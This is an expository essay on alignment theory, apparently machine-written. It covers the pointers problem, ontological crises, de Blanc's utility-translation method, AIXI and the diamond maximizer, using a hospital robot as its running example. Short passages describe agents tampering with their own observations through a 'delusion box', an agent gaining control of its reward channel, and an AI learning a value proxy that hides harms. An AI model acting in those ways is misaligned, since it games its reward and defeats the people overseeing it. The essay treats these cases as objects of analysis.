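# Value pointers and ontological crises in systems without a separate world model and utility function

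## What do the two problems assume about an agent?

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Much of its theory starts from a picture borrowed from economics and decision theory, in which an agent has a model of the world and a rule for scoring situations in that model, and picks the action with the best expected score. Two problems arise from this picture. The pointers problem is how to say what a person's values refer to outside that person's own model of the world. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model with a new one in which its old goal is undefined.

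Theorists posed both problems for idealised agents, which they defined as having a separate world model and utility function. A neural network's internal structure develops during training, so it may not be divided this way. How far the two problems apply to real systems depends on how closely those systems match the idealised agents.

### A robot with a thermometer

Suppose a hospital robot's only sensor is a thermometer, and the robot can either give the patient an antibiotic or wait. Its task is to keep the patient free of infection. The thermometer shows only "high" or "normal", so the robot has to infer whether the patient has an infection.

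The agent needs a world model to do that. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that researchers disagree about what the term means. In the broad sense that matters for the two problems, a world model is whatever a system uses to predict how the world is and how it will change. The paper describes this using a standard mathematical framework, the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a hidden state. The agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state but does not fully reveal it. The agent therefore keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, and updates it with every observation.

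The thermometer reading is an observation, while the infection is a latent variable, meaning a quantity in the world model that the robot infers and never directly observes. A world model's ontology is the set of things and states it represents. This robot's ontology contains infected and uninfected patients, high and normal readings, and doses of antibiotic. Philosophers use the same word for the study of what reality is like, but computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality, as Pärnpuu (2016) explains in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*. An ontology in this second sense can be wrong, and an engineer can replace it.

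Suppose one patient in ten has an infection, and the reading is high for 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others. Among a hundred patients, nine infected and nine healthy ones have a high reading, so a patient with a high reading has a one in two chance of being infected. For a patient with a normal reading, the chance is one in 82.

A utility function is a rule that gives each state of the world a number saying how desirable it is. Let the robot's function give 1 to a patient without an infection and 0 to a patient with one, and subtract 0.1 for the side effects of any antibiotic. The robot does not know which state is the true one, so it works with expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, wrote down the formula for a utility that depends on a single hidden true-or-false variable $s$:

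$$u(h) = P(s{=}\text{true} \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, s{=}\text{true}) + P(s{=}\text{false} \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, s{=}\text{false})$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations, and $q$ is the model the agent has inferred from it. If infections do not clear by themselves and the antibiotic cures 80% of them, waiting after a high reading has an expected utility of 0.5. Treating leaves the patient free of infection with probability 0.9, which gives an expected utility of 0.8 after the deduction, so the robot treats. After a normal reading, waiting scores about 0.99 and treating about 0.90, so the robot waits.

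The robot scores a hidden variable instead of the reading, which would be simpler, because a robot that scored readings could do well by putting the thermometer on ice. Hibbard was answering an argument of this kind by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations, and argued that several common sorts of agent would choose to use it. A robot whose utility depends on the infection gains nothing by using ice, because its model predicts that the infection will still be there.

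Hibbard acknowledges a drawback to this remedy. If the agent has to learn its model, the designer must write the utility function before the model exists, by specifying structures that the designer hopes the model will contain. If nothing in the model matches those specifications, the agent fails or keeps searching for something that does.

### Policies with and without a model

All that arithmetic boils down to two lines: treat on a high reading, wait on a normal one. A rule of this kind, which turns what a system has observed into its next action, is a policy. A robot could have exactly this policy without any variable for infection. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, engineers distinguish two routes to a policy. A model-based learner learns to predict what its actions will do, and plans with the predictions. A model-free learner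 adjusts its actions, or its estimates of how well each action pays, directly from the rewards, and nobody gives it a predictive model or explicitly teaches it one. (It might form one anyway. That is an empirical matter.)

The two robots normally behave the same way, but they respond differently if the bacteria become resistant and the antibiotic no longer cures anyone. A model-based robot that is told this changes one number in its model, calculates that treating scores 0.4 and waiting scores 0.5, and stops treating. The model-free robot keeps treating until enough poor rewards have changed its policy.

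Psychologists use a similar contrast to tell goals from habits in animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes the test, reward devaluation, in which the experimenter makes an outcome stop being rewarding, for instance by moving the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat stops running to the old place after very little retraining, the experimenter counts that as evidence of a goal, whereas a rat that keeps running there has a habit. The test is a good one for flexibility, but it observes only behaviour, so it doesn't show what mechanism produces that flexibility.

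### Whose model?

Suppose that engineers give the model-based robot a new world model that predicts temperatures more accurately. Instead of "infected" and "not infected", it has counts for several hundred species of bacteria and a measure of the patient's immune response. None of these variables is the infection variable, and most healthy patients carry many of the species without harm. The utility function still takes "infected" as its input, so it returns no number for any state in the new model, and the robot cannot compare its two actions. This is an ontological crisis. De Blanc (2011) described the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, held that an agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goals, and proposed a way to translate the new model's states into those of the old. The more general task of linking a goal to the right things in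 a model whose form nobody knew in advance is called ontology identification.

In the pointers problem, the patient wants to be strong again, not just to think she is. "Strength" is a latent variable in her model of herself. She infers it from how the stairs feel and how soon she tires. The robot's model includes bacteria and antibodies but nothing about stairs. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asks which functions of which variables, in the world or in some other model, match the latent variables in a person's model, and what "match" means.

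An agent's latent variables may not match anything in the world. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives the extreme example of an agent that is connected to a light sensor and a motor in an office, but whose model describes a world made of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Its predictions will be bad and its latent variables correspond to nothing in the office, but it is still a valid Bayesian agent because it updates probabilities on evidence and maximises expected utility.

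An ontological crisis concerns the AI's own model, while the pointers problem concerns the model of the person whom the AI is meant to help. Showing that an AI lacks a utility function therefore does not by itself remove the pointers problem. The argument that puzzles about utility functions and their inputs are obsolete because modern AI systems have no utility function confuses the two problems. If the robot had only its two-line policy, with no model or utility function, it could not have an ontological crisis of the kind just described, because it would have no goal written in terms of a model. But the patient's values would be the same, and whoever trained the robot would still have had to choose a reward, and so decide which measurable thing would stand in for her strength. Removing the pointers problem would require showing either that people's values do not depend on latent variables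 or that an AI can serve those values without anyone having to specify what they refer to.

### The separability assumption

The model-based robot fits the theory because its imaginary designer built it to fit. What the theory takes for granted about such an agent comes to three claims, which together make up the separability assumption:

1. The agent has a world model with identifiable variables.
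2. The agent's values are a function of those variables.
3. The model can change while that function stays fixed.

A model can predict well without having identifiable variables. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a model of a biased die can include a hidden bias, or only complicated correlations among the rolls, and make the same predictions either way. Similarly, the robot could forecast tomorrow's reading from all the past readings without a variable for infection. A utility function over infections would then have no variable to refer to. The Shanghai team draw a related distinction between models for understanding, which isolate the entities and mechanisms behind the data, and models for predicting, which simulate how the world will unfold. They note that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still fail to preserve the hidden state that an agent would need for control.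 Both alignment problems require a model for understanding.

The claim that values are a function of the model's variables is a further assumption. A system could have an excellent model of infection and still act from a trained tendency to give antibiotics whenever it sees a high reading. This tendency favours an action in a circumstance rather than ranking states of the world.

The two problems also assume that one can change an agent's model and keep its values. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, trace this idea through decision theory into reinforcement learning, where designers define the states independently of the reward and then compute the reward from the states. They call this independence a "foundational implicit assumption" and offer an alternative in which an agent's goals determine which states it distinguishes. For example, a person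 needs to represent the pedestrian signal when crossing a busy road, and which taxis are free when hailing one. If all of an agent's representations depend on its goals in this way, it has no goal-independent description of the world and no separate utility function to carry over to a new model.

The proposal shows that a coherent account of purposeful behaviour does not have to assume separability. But it is a theory, mainly about biological minds, and Amir and colleagues simplify it by holding the agent's model of its environment fixed, so it does not cover what happens to the agent's goals when that model turns out to be wrong.

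An ontological crisis in its original form requires all three claims to be true of the AI. If only the third were false, the robot's goal would change whenever its model did, so the goal would never be undefined. That might well be worse, since nothing would stop working and alert the staff to the change. The pointers problem requires the first two claims to be true of the person. The third becomes relevant when somebody tries to carry her values over, unchanged, into a model that is not hers.

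### Inside the machine or only in the description

"The robot believes that the patient is infected and wants her cured" can mean two things. It can describe the robot's internal structure, in which one part holds a probability of infection, another computes utilities, and the two together produce the action. Or it can be an as-if description, a set of beliefs and a utility function that reproduce the robot's behaviour, whether or not they exist inside it. An as-if description fits the two-line robot perfectly, since the robot acts just as an expected-utility maximiser would.

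Decision theorists have long divided along this line into mentalists and behaviourists. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) describes both camps and the theorem that behaviourists in economics rely on. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity (if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. The representation has a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

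Savage's theorem derives that uniqueness from the agent's preferences over every possible act, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states, including many that nobody will ever offer. Watching a robot on a ward reveals almost none of these preferences. Suppose a second robot's model gives infection half the probability at each reading, and its utility function makes infection twice as bad. The expected benefit of treatment is the same for both robots, so they make the same choice every time. A side bet on the laboratory result would distinguish them, but the ward doesn't offer side bets. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) makes the general point that behaviour does not reveal an agent's preferences to someone who does not know its beliefs, and that the beliefs are just as hard to infer without knowing something about the preferences.

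Whether an agent actually contains a separate world model and utility function hardly matters for many purposes, but it does matter for ontological crises. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a study of the beliefs that researchers elicit from language models, allows that an agent can usefully count as having beliefs even if it does not exactly maximise any utility function. It also treats an agent whose preferences merely vary with the evidence about a hidden state as observably the same as an agent with beliefs about that state, and describes both as having beliefs. That choice is reasonable for predicting what a system will do. But an ontological crisis is a breakdown in a mechanism, and an as-if description does not include one. After any change in behaviour, the observer can simply fit a new utility function. The claim that a trained network could have an ontological crisis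 is therefore a claim about how the network works internally.

Looking inside a system may not cleanly settle what its goal is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise attempts to detect goals from behaviour or from a network's internal activity, and conclude that both kinds of measurement show only how well a formal model fits the system. One of their objections is that it is very hard in general to tell which of two similar goals a system has, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin. Similarly, the robot's goal could be no infection, or no infection by Friday. If the robot has a hand-written utility function, an engineer can read the answer in the file, so the conclusion is surely too strong for that case. The objection still stands for a network that nobody wrote by hand, until someone finds an equally readable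 specification of the goal inside it.

### Three possible answers

The two problems might disappear in systems that nobody designed to have a separate world model and utility function. But the AI's lack of a utility function would not be enough to make them disappear, for the reason given in the patient example.

The two problems might persist, either because trained systems turn out to contain separable models and goals after all or because the problems never depended on such parts. Pärnpuu takes the second view of ontology identification. He argues that the problem arises from intent, because people build a system for a purpose, want it to learn, and want it to keep serving that purpose afterward. He uses the language of utility as a convenient abstraction and thinks the problem is largely independent of architecture. He acknowledges the objection that some researchers want open-ended systems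 with no fixed goals to preserve, but replies that even those systems must keep goals and actions connected as their models change.

Or the problems might change form. If the hospital started giving every patient a drug that suppresses fever, the robot with the two-line policy would get normal readings and wait, leaving infections untreated. This would happen even though the robot has no utility function that could become undefined and no model that anyone has replaced.

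## What happens to a utility function when its world model is replaced?

The robot in de Blanc's original example has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers know classical physics, so they write a utility function that defines temperature by the movement of atoms. Then the robot adopts quantum physics. The new model has no clearly defined atoms, and may not refer to atoms at all, so the utility function has no input, even though the region's temperature hasn't changed.

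The programmers could avoid this by giving the robot a model that never changes, but such a robot would not be very capable. They could also wait until it has learned its final model and then write the utility function. But to assign utilities by hand, they would have to understand the model's states, and possibly nobody will understand a model that a machine has learned from experience. De Blanc therefore proposes writing the goal in a model that people understand and translating it automatically into the others, ideally before anyone switches the agent on. The 2011 paper simplifies this to an old model, $O_0$, and a new one, $O_1$.

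### Translating the goal

The paper uses finite state models, which have hidden states, actions and observations like the decision process described earlier, but only finitely many states. Two kinds of matrix contain all the probabilities. Each action $x$ has a transition matrix $T^x$, whose column $j$ lists the probabilities of the next state when the current state is $j$. The output matrix $A$ has a row for each observation, and its column $j$ lists the probabilities of those observations in state $j$.

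A function $\phi$ translates the new model into the old one by mapping each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is $U \circ \phi$, which scores a new state by averaging the utilities of the old states, weighted by their probabilities under $\phi$. As a matrix, $\phi$ has a row for each old state and a column for each new one, and every column adds up to 1.

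The result then depends on the choice of $\phi$. De Blanc requires $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are identical apart from their labels, $\phi$ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. Since both are models of the same reality, we can expect them to resemble each other.

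To measure closeness, the method adds a second map from old states to new ones, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. The method predicts an action's effect in the new model by translating the new state into old states, applying the old transition matrix and translating the result back. The product, $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, should be close to $T_1^x$. Observations need only one translation because the agent has the same sensors throughout, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ to $A_0$.

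The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero if the two are the same. If $p$ makes an outcome certain and $q$ gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows, it is infinite. For matrices, one adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps is the one that minimises

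$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

(The formula printed in the paper translates the output matrices twice, which their dimensions do not allow. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

### Four cells become five

The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four cells have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. The corridor is deterministic, so every column of the matrices contains a single 1. In $T_0^R$, the matrix for moving right, the first three columns have their 1 in the row for the next cell to the right, and the fourth column has its 1 in the fourth row.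 The output matrix $A_0$ has three rows, one for each thing the agent can see, and its two middle columns are identical.

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that it might, at a stretch, stop one cell short because the corridor is longer than expected, but finds any other answer counterintuitive.

A hill-climbing program searched for the maps by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the total. It found several local optima, meaning solutions that no small adjustment improves. The best of ten runs gave this $\phi$, shown with the utilities that result from it:

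| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| First (left end) | First | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 |
| Third (middle) | Second with probability 0.503, third with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth | 1 |

Only the new middle cell corresponds to more than one old cell. The right end keeps its utility of 1, so the agent goes there.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old cells, where the middle two return to themselves with probabilities of about 0.85, but the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as the second or the fourth. The simulations are imperfect for the same reason. In the new model, a step to the right from the second cell always leads to the third. When the step is simulated through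 the old model, it leads to the third cell with a probability of only 0.283 and usually leads to the fourth. That one column adds about 1.26 to the total.

None of this affects a goal at the right end, which the agent can see and which $\phi$ matches exactly. The same matrix preserves other goals less accurately. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the new middle cell would get about half the goal's utility. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, with smaller steps in the middle. The agent would then prefer an even chance of the third or the fifth cell to the certainty of the fourth, whereas with equal steps it would be indifferent. This preference is an artifact of how the search fitted five cells to four.

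### What the method leaves out

The paper presents the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The two maps in the corridor example contain only forty numbers. But a model with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 states, so a single map between two such models has over a million entries. With three hundred variables, a model has about $10^{90}$ states. The search also may not find the best map. If it stops at a poor one, the agent still gets a complete utility function and acts on it.

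De Blanc leaves continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and changes to the agent's sensors or motors for later work. Changed sensors look like the most serious of these, because only the shared observations and actions connect the two models.

More computing power would not solve two other problems. Suppose the old model contains two rooms that look alike and respond alike to every action, but the utility function assigns a higher value to one of them. Swapping the two in $\phi$ leaves the total unchanged, so the criterion cannot determine which new room should get the higher value. And because every column of $\phi$ adds up to 1, each new state must be treated as a mixture of old ones, even if the thing the agent was supposed to care about never existed. Pärnpuu gives the example of a system meant to locate the sister of someone who has no sister. If she has a location in every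 state of the old model, the translation will still give her one.

*What's a good ontology?*, a 2015 blog post, calls the paper a preliminary attempt whose message is essentially that small changes in an ontology should produce nearly equivalent utility functions. That is fair, since going from four cells to five is a small change, and the paper never applies its method to the temperature robot. *Ontological Crises* (2018) objects that writers on the subject usually choose examples where it is moderately obvious what people would want. Stuart Armstrong, who works on extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, makes a similar point in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He says a car painted a new colour is trivially still a car, but after an extreme change of ontology it can be "really not clear what to do". The corridor therefore tests whether an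 algorithm can reproduce an answer that everyone already knows, while for the hard cases there may be no agreed answer to check it against.

### Goals defined over sensory input

An agent can avoid an ontological crisis if its utility function depends only on its percepts, the data from its sensors. The set of possible percept sequences stays the same however often the agent replaces its model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent, works this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as an agent that treats every computable environment and reward function as a hypothesis, gives exponentially more initial probability to simpler ones, and chooses actions for their expected long-run reward. No other agent has a higher expected reward under those initial probabilities. AIXI can move from classical to quantum physics without translating its utility function, because in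 both cases the reward is a number arriving through the same channel.

De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and it comes from an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) likewise expects a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind to behave as intended only until it can gain decisive control over its reward channel.

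Ring and Orseau's argument, as set out by Hibbard, quantifies an agent's incentive to use a delusion box. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that a box exists that would deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and let $r$ be the average reward it could earn without the box. Choosing the box is worth at least $P$, and not choosing it is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$. The box is therefore the better choice once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-r)$, which is about 0.71 if $r$ is 0.6. If the box exists, exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, but the incentive is clear enough.

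An agent can have goals over percepts other than reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because alignment may require a goal that the user can specify. These functions still score histories of actions and percepts, so they avoid the crisis in the same way, but the user has to express what she wants as a pattern in those histories.

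Even then, the designer cannot ignore the models entirely, because the best policy can depend on how the designer interprets a gap in their predictions. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time, and Wyeth and Hutter show that one can read this as a chance of death or as plain ignorance. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another has a one in two chance each time of ending the interaction and otherwise gives a reward of 2. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If nothing follows the end, always taking the first action is worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 2/3. If the designer instead treats the missing probability as a defect in the prediction and rescales the rest to add up to 1, always taking the second is worth 2.

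### The diamond maximizer

An agent with goals about the world has to be able to find the relevant parts of the world in its model. The standard illustration comes from Arbital, a website on AI alignment started by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks for a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A companion page, *diamond maximizer*, explains that the thought experiment separates the difficulties caused by the complexity of human values from those that arise even for a simple goal.

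The programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, and even if they do, they may not be able to find the atoms in the agent's model. The second difficulty is severe for AIXI because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict sensory data. A program that predicts well presumably represents the environment somehow, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in the program.

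Arbital describes AIXI-atomic, a restricted version of AIXI whose programmers know only the physics of about 1900. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms in a fixed format. Carbon is object type 6, and each atom comes with a list of the atoms bonded to it, so the utility function measures diamond by counting type-6 objects with exactly four type-6 neighbours. Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses describes such a world directly. The simplest one that fits is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent will then try to maximise diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours.

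The agent in Soares's version can adopt the nuclear model, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Its tool for identifying carbon atoms finds none, so every outcome in the new model gets the same score. Suppose the agent assigns 99.9% probability to nuclear physics and 0.1% to universes with indivisible carbon atoms. When it compares two actions, the identical scores cancel out, so its choice depends only on the 0.1%. An engineer who patched an undefined utility function to return zero whenever it recognises nothing would therefore get an agent that acts decisively on hypotheses it considers almost certainly false.

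A new representation is enough to break the link between an agent's goal and its world model, even without a revolution in physics. Arbital expects an agent to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers what underlies quarks.

### Finding carbon again

A sensible person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls getting an agent to do this "utility rebinding" and says nobody has even a candidate formula for it. That is slightly overstated, because de Blanc's $\phi$ is a candidate for small finite models.

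Much of the proposed work starts by restricting the agent to hypotheses whose contents a utility function can refer to. For example, they might all be causal models, which specify variables and how these influence one another. A goal could then refer to "the cause of this picture". But a causal model can also represent a computer that runs some other program, and then the diamonds are represented inside that program, where the utility function can't easily refer to them.

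If the model is readable, the agent could search it for descriptions of the things its utility function refers to. To find carbon, it would look for objects built from six of one component, six of another and six of a third, and it would repeat the search whenever the model changed. The programmers would have to guess how the model will represent carbon. Hibbard's specifications work similarly. One of his toy agents has a goal that refers to the environment variable it does not observe, which is ambiguous if the learned model contains several unobserved variables.

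Labelled examples would require less guessing. Programmers could show the agent pictures of diamonds and define the goal as whatever caused them, although the causes of a picture include the lamp and the photographer as well as the stone. Soares suggests that a system could reinterpret its labelled examples each time it finds a better model, but thinks the idea is far from usable. He and Arbital both put more hope in models with several levels, in which an aeroplane has wings for the purposes of aerodynamics and atoms for the purposes of chemistry. A goal attached to the level of hard, clear crystals might survive a change in the physics underneath. Neither had a formal theory of such models. (The later work on natural latents, variables that different models can be expected to share, is one attempt at part of it.)

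The agent could also ask its programmers. Arbital objects that the agent must be able to identify its programmers too, and if their definition mentions carbon atoms, it fails at the same moment as the definition of diamond. An unsigned comment below the page argues that whatever process originally taught the agent what a programmer is should also work under the new physics, and that the concept would probably adjust along with the agent's other beliefs. Further comments there describe the whole problem as an artefact of the diamond example, which tempts people to write out a model by hand and point to the diamonds in it. According to these comments, everyone agrees that this strategy is hopeless for real systems.

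This is a strong objection to treating AIXI-atomic as a forecast. Engineers who expect an AI to learn its concepts have no reason to encode carbon as the number 6, and the researcher Alex Turner later proposed training an agent to seek diamonds instead of writing the goal by hand. But the same comments accept that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a problem. Also, a concept that adjusts smoothly to new evidence helps only if the agent's goal is connected to it, and the objection assumes that it is.

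People may be able to postpone the problem by supervising each change. Pärnpuu argued in 2016 that it was not yet a practical problem, because programmers found it easier to redesign a system themselves than to let it replace its own representations. Such supervision works as long as people can read the new model as fast as the system revises it.

### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that when a utility function is translated into a new world model, Y should by default take X's place if X turns out to consist of Y. Its example is people who value warmth, and who want the world to be warm as well as to feel warm themselves. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Some people despair because they think this means there is no heat, only particles. The essay recommends concluding instead that heat has parts,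 and that warm water is still warm. In this context, "there is really no heat" is partly a claim about values, namely that only the basic constituents of the universe can matter.

The principle is harder to apply if the old model was wrong about more than the details. If these people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, they might have decided that caloric was the good thing about warmth. Looking for the fluid's nearest equivalent, they might then settle on electricity. The essay suggests that they return to the feeling about warmth they had before the theory and attach it to kinetic energy. De Blanc's criterion would probably reach kinetic energy directly, because it matches states by their observable effects, and a hot object raises a thermometer's reading in either theory. So the nearest equivalent depends on whether one compares what things are like or what effects they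 have.

It is not always clear how far back to go when rebuilding a value to fit a new world model. The essay describes Alice, who believes in private property and then learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the public atmosphere. Her belief did not rest on a factual mistake, so she could transfer her whole theory of property to a world of atoms. She could also start again from her feelings about ownership and reward. The essay gives arguments for both and leaves the choice open.

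Consistency also does not settle whether to rescue a value at all. An agent that has stopped valuing warmth and an agent that values kinetic energy are both consistent, and neither has any reason to become the other. The essay's argument appeals to the intuition of people who are still undecided. They will probably find it more sensible to keep the value than to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. A programmer could not rely on this argument to persuade an AI that did not already share that intuition.

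A better model can also reveal cases that the old goal does not cover. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The definition in *diamond maximizer* includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but a programmer who had never heard of neutrons could not have made that choice. Arbital compares this to the discovery that minds have parts. Someone who has always valued persons then has to decide how much to value a chimpanzee, which has some of the parts and lacks others. Knowing every fact about chimpanzee brains would not settle that question, and neither would having a perfect map between the two models.

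## What should an AI aim at if a person values things its model lacks?

De Blanc's corridor agent can compare its two models, but a patient and the robot that treats her have one model each, and neither can read the other's. Wentworth argues that this causes a problem even if the person is perfectly rational and has an exact utility function.

### Valuing what one cannot see

The argument treats the person as an ideal Bayesian agent. Her world model is a causal model with a set of variables $X$, and she chooses the action $x$ that maximises

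$$\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid do(X_a = x)]$$

Here $X_a$ is the variable for her own action, and "do" means that she sets it herself instead of finding it already set. (Patients who take antibiotics are sicker on average than people who don't, but that is no reason to refuse one.)

Most of the variables in $X$ are latent, including those for trees, cars and other people, and more data would not always determine their values. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

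Her utility depends on the true values of these latent variables, not on her estimates of them, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that she will ever learn the value of $u(X)$. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago, for example, hopes that the friend has had a happy life, but may never find out. Wentworth's later review of the essay adds the case of people who pay to have their names engraved on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. If somebody leaves the plaque off at the last minute, the buyers will never know, but they won't have got what they wanted.

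The model also has to describe a world much larger than the head that contains it. Programs can handle a similar problem with lazy evaluation, which stores a rule for generating values and computes each value only when it is needed. This lets a program work with an infinite list. Wentworth thinks that people's world models and values work similarly. Suppose that a person's $u$ is a sum of terms $f(X_1) + f(X_2) + \dots$, one for each person in the world, and that her decision affects only the third person. To choose, she compares $f(X_3)$ under each option and ignores the rest of the sum. She can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger. An AI whose actions affect people in Mumbai would need the terms for them, which she has never had any reason to compute.

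An AI trying to maximise $u(X)$ on her behalf can use either her model or its own. With her model, every variable in $u$ has a value, but the AI predicts no better than she does. Its own model may predict very well but give no values for the variables in $u$. Improving the AI's model doesn't help, because the problematic variables are in her model, which engineers can't choose.

Wentworth thinks there is hope for some variables. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. "Ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" probably don't refer to anything.

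### The genocide that stays out of the news

Suppose an AI tries to learn a person's values by showing her pictures from possible worlds and asking her to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in an obscure country. She would hate this, but the AI doesn't yet know that it matters, so it doesn't try to show her.

As a made-up example, suppose she sees twenty pictures of each world. If the press ignores the killing, one picture in a thousand shows a mass grave, and she has a 2% chance of seeing one. If the press covers it, one picture in ten does, and her chance is 88%. She will usually rank the world with the reported genocide far below a peaceful one, but will almost always rank the world with the unreported genocide equal to the peaceful one. The AI therefore learns that she objects to mass graves appearing in the news.

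Wentworth says the AI went wrong by maximising her estimate of her utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, instead of $u(X)$ itself. He adds that this explanation assumes $u(X)$ has a true value from which the estimate can differ, and the pointers problem leaves open whether it does.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them. That removes the pictures, but she then has to predict the outcomes herself. The quantity to maximise is $\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid do(X_{AI} = x)]$, where $X_{AI}$ is the AI's action. The expectation has to be taken under her model because $u$ has no meaning outside it. She would need enough time and brainpower to trace the effects of each action, and a model accurate enough to get them right. That model has to be right about the latent variables, which testing it against observations may not establish, because two models can predict all the same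 observations and still differ on those variables. The action would also have to exist in her model. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might not fit anywhere in a premodern thinker's world model.

Watching her choices doesn't get around the difficulty, because they depend only on what she expects. For any utility function over latent variables, one can define another over her observations $o$ and actions $a$ that leads to exactly the same choices:

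$$u'(o, a) = \mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid o, do(a)]$$

An AI that learned $u'$ would predict her behaviour perfectly, even though neither strength nor the happiness of strangers is an input to $u'$. The two functions give different scores when the AI knows something that she doesn't. If her symptoms improve while her muscles waste away unnoticed, $u'$ is still high.

The AI can do better if it also knows what the person believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formally models a person who cares about certain features of an episode. One function gives the amount of each feature the episode contains, and another gives the amount she believes it contains after watching. Her feedback is a weighted sum of the believed amounts, and the episode's real value to her is the sum of the true amounts with the same weights.

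For instance, suppose the patient rates her days, she cares only about strength and comfort (freedom from pain), and the AI knows her beliefs about both. On Monday she believes her strength is 0.8 and her comfort 0.5, and rates the day 2.1. On Tuesday she believes they are 0.2 and 0.5, and rates it 0.9. The only weights that fit are 2 for strength and 1 for comfort. If her strength on Monday was really 0.4, the day was worth 1.3 to her, not 2.1. But if her beliefs about strength and comfort always rose and fell together, the AI couldn't determine the two weights separately, however many ratings she gave.

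The paper's example is a robot hand that has to press a button in a grid of four cells. The person watches from below, so the hand can seem to be at the button when it isn't. If the learner assumes that she rewards only presses, and that rotating or mirroring the scene makes no difference to her, it can work out what she values from her feedback. Without the symmetry assumption, several sets of values fit the feedback equally well. The learner does not need her exact model and can use a more detailed one, as long as it can represent everything in hers and no ambiguity remains.

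This is a good answer to the worry that mistaken people give useless feedback, but it doesn't explain how the learner would know what strength is. The function from episodes to true amounts of each feature is an input to the method, and the pointers problem is the question of where that function comes from.

### Demski's sub-problems

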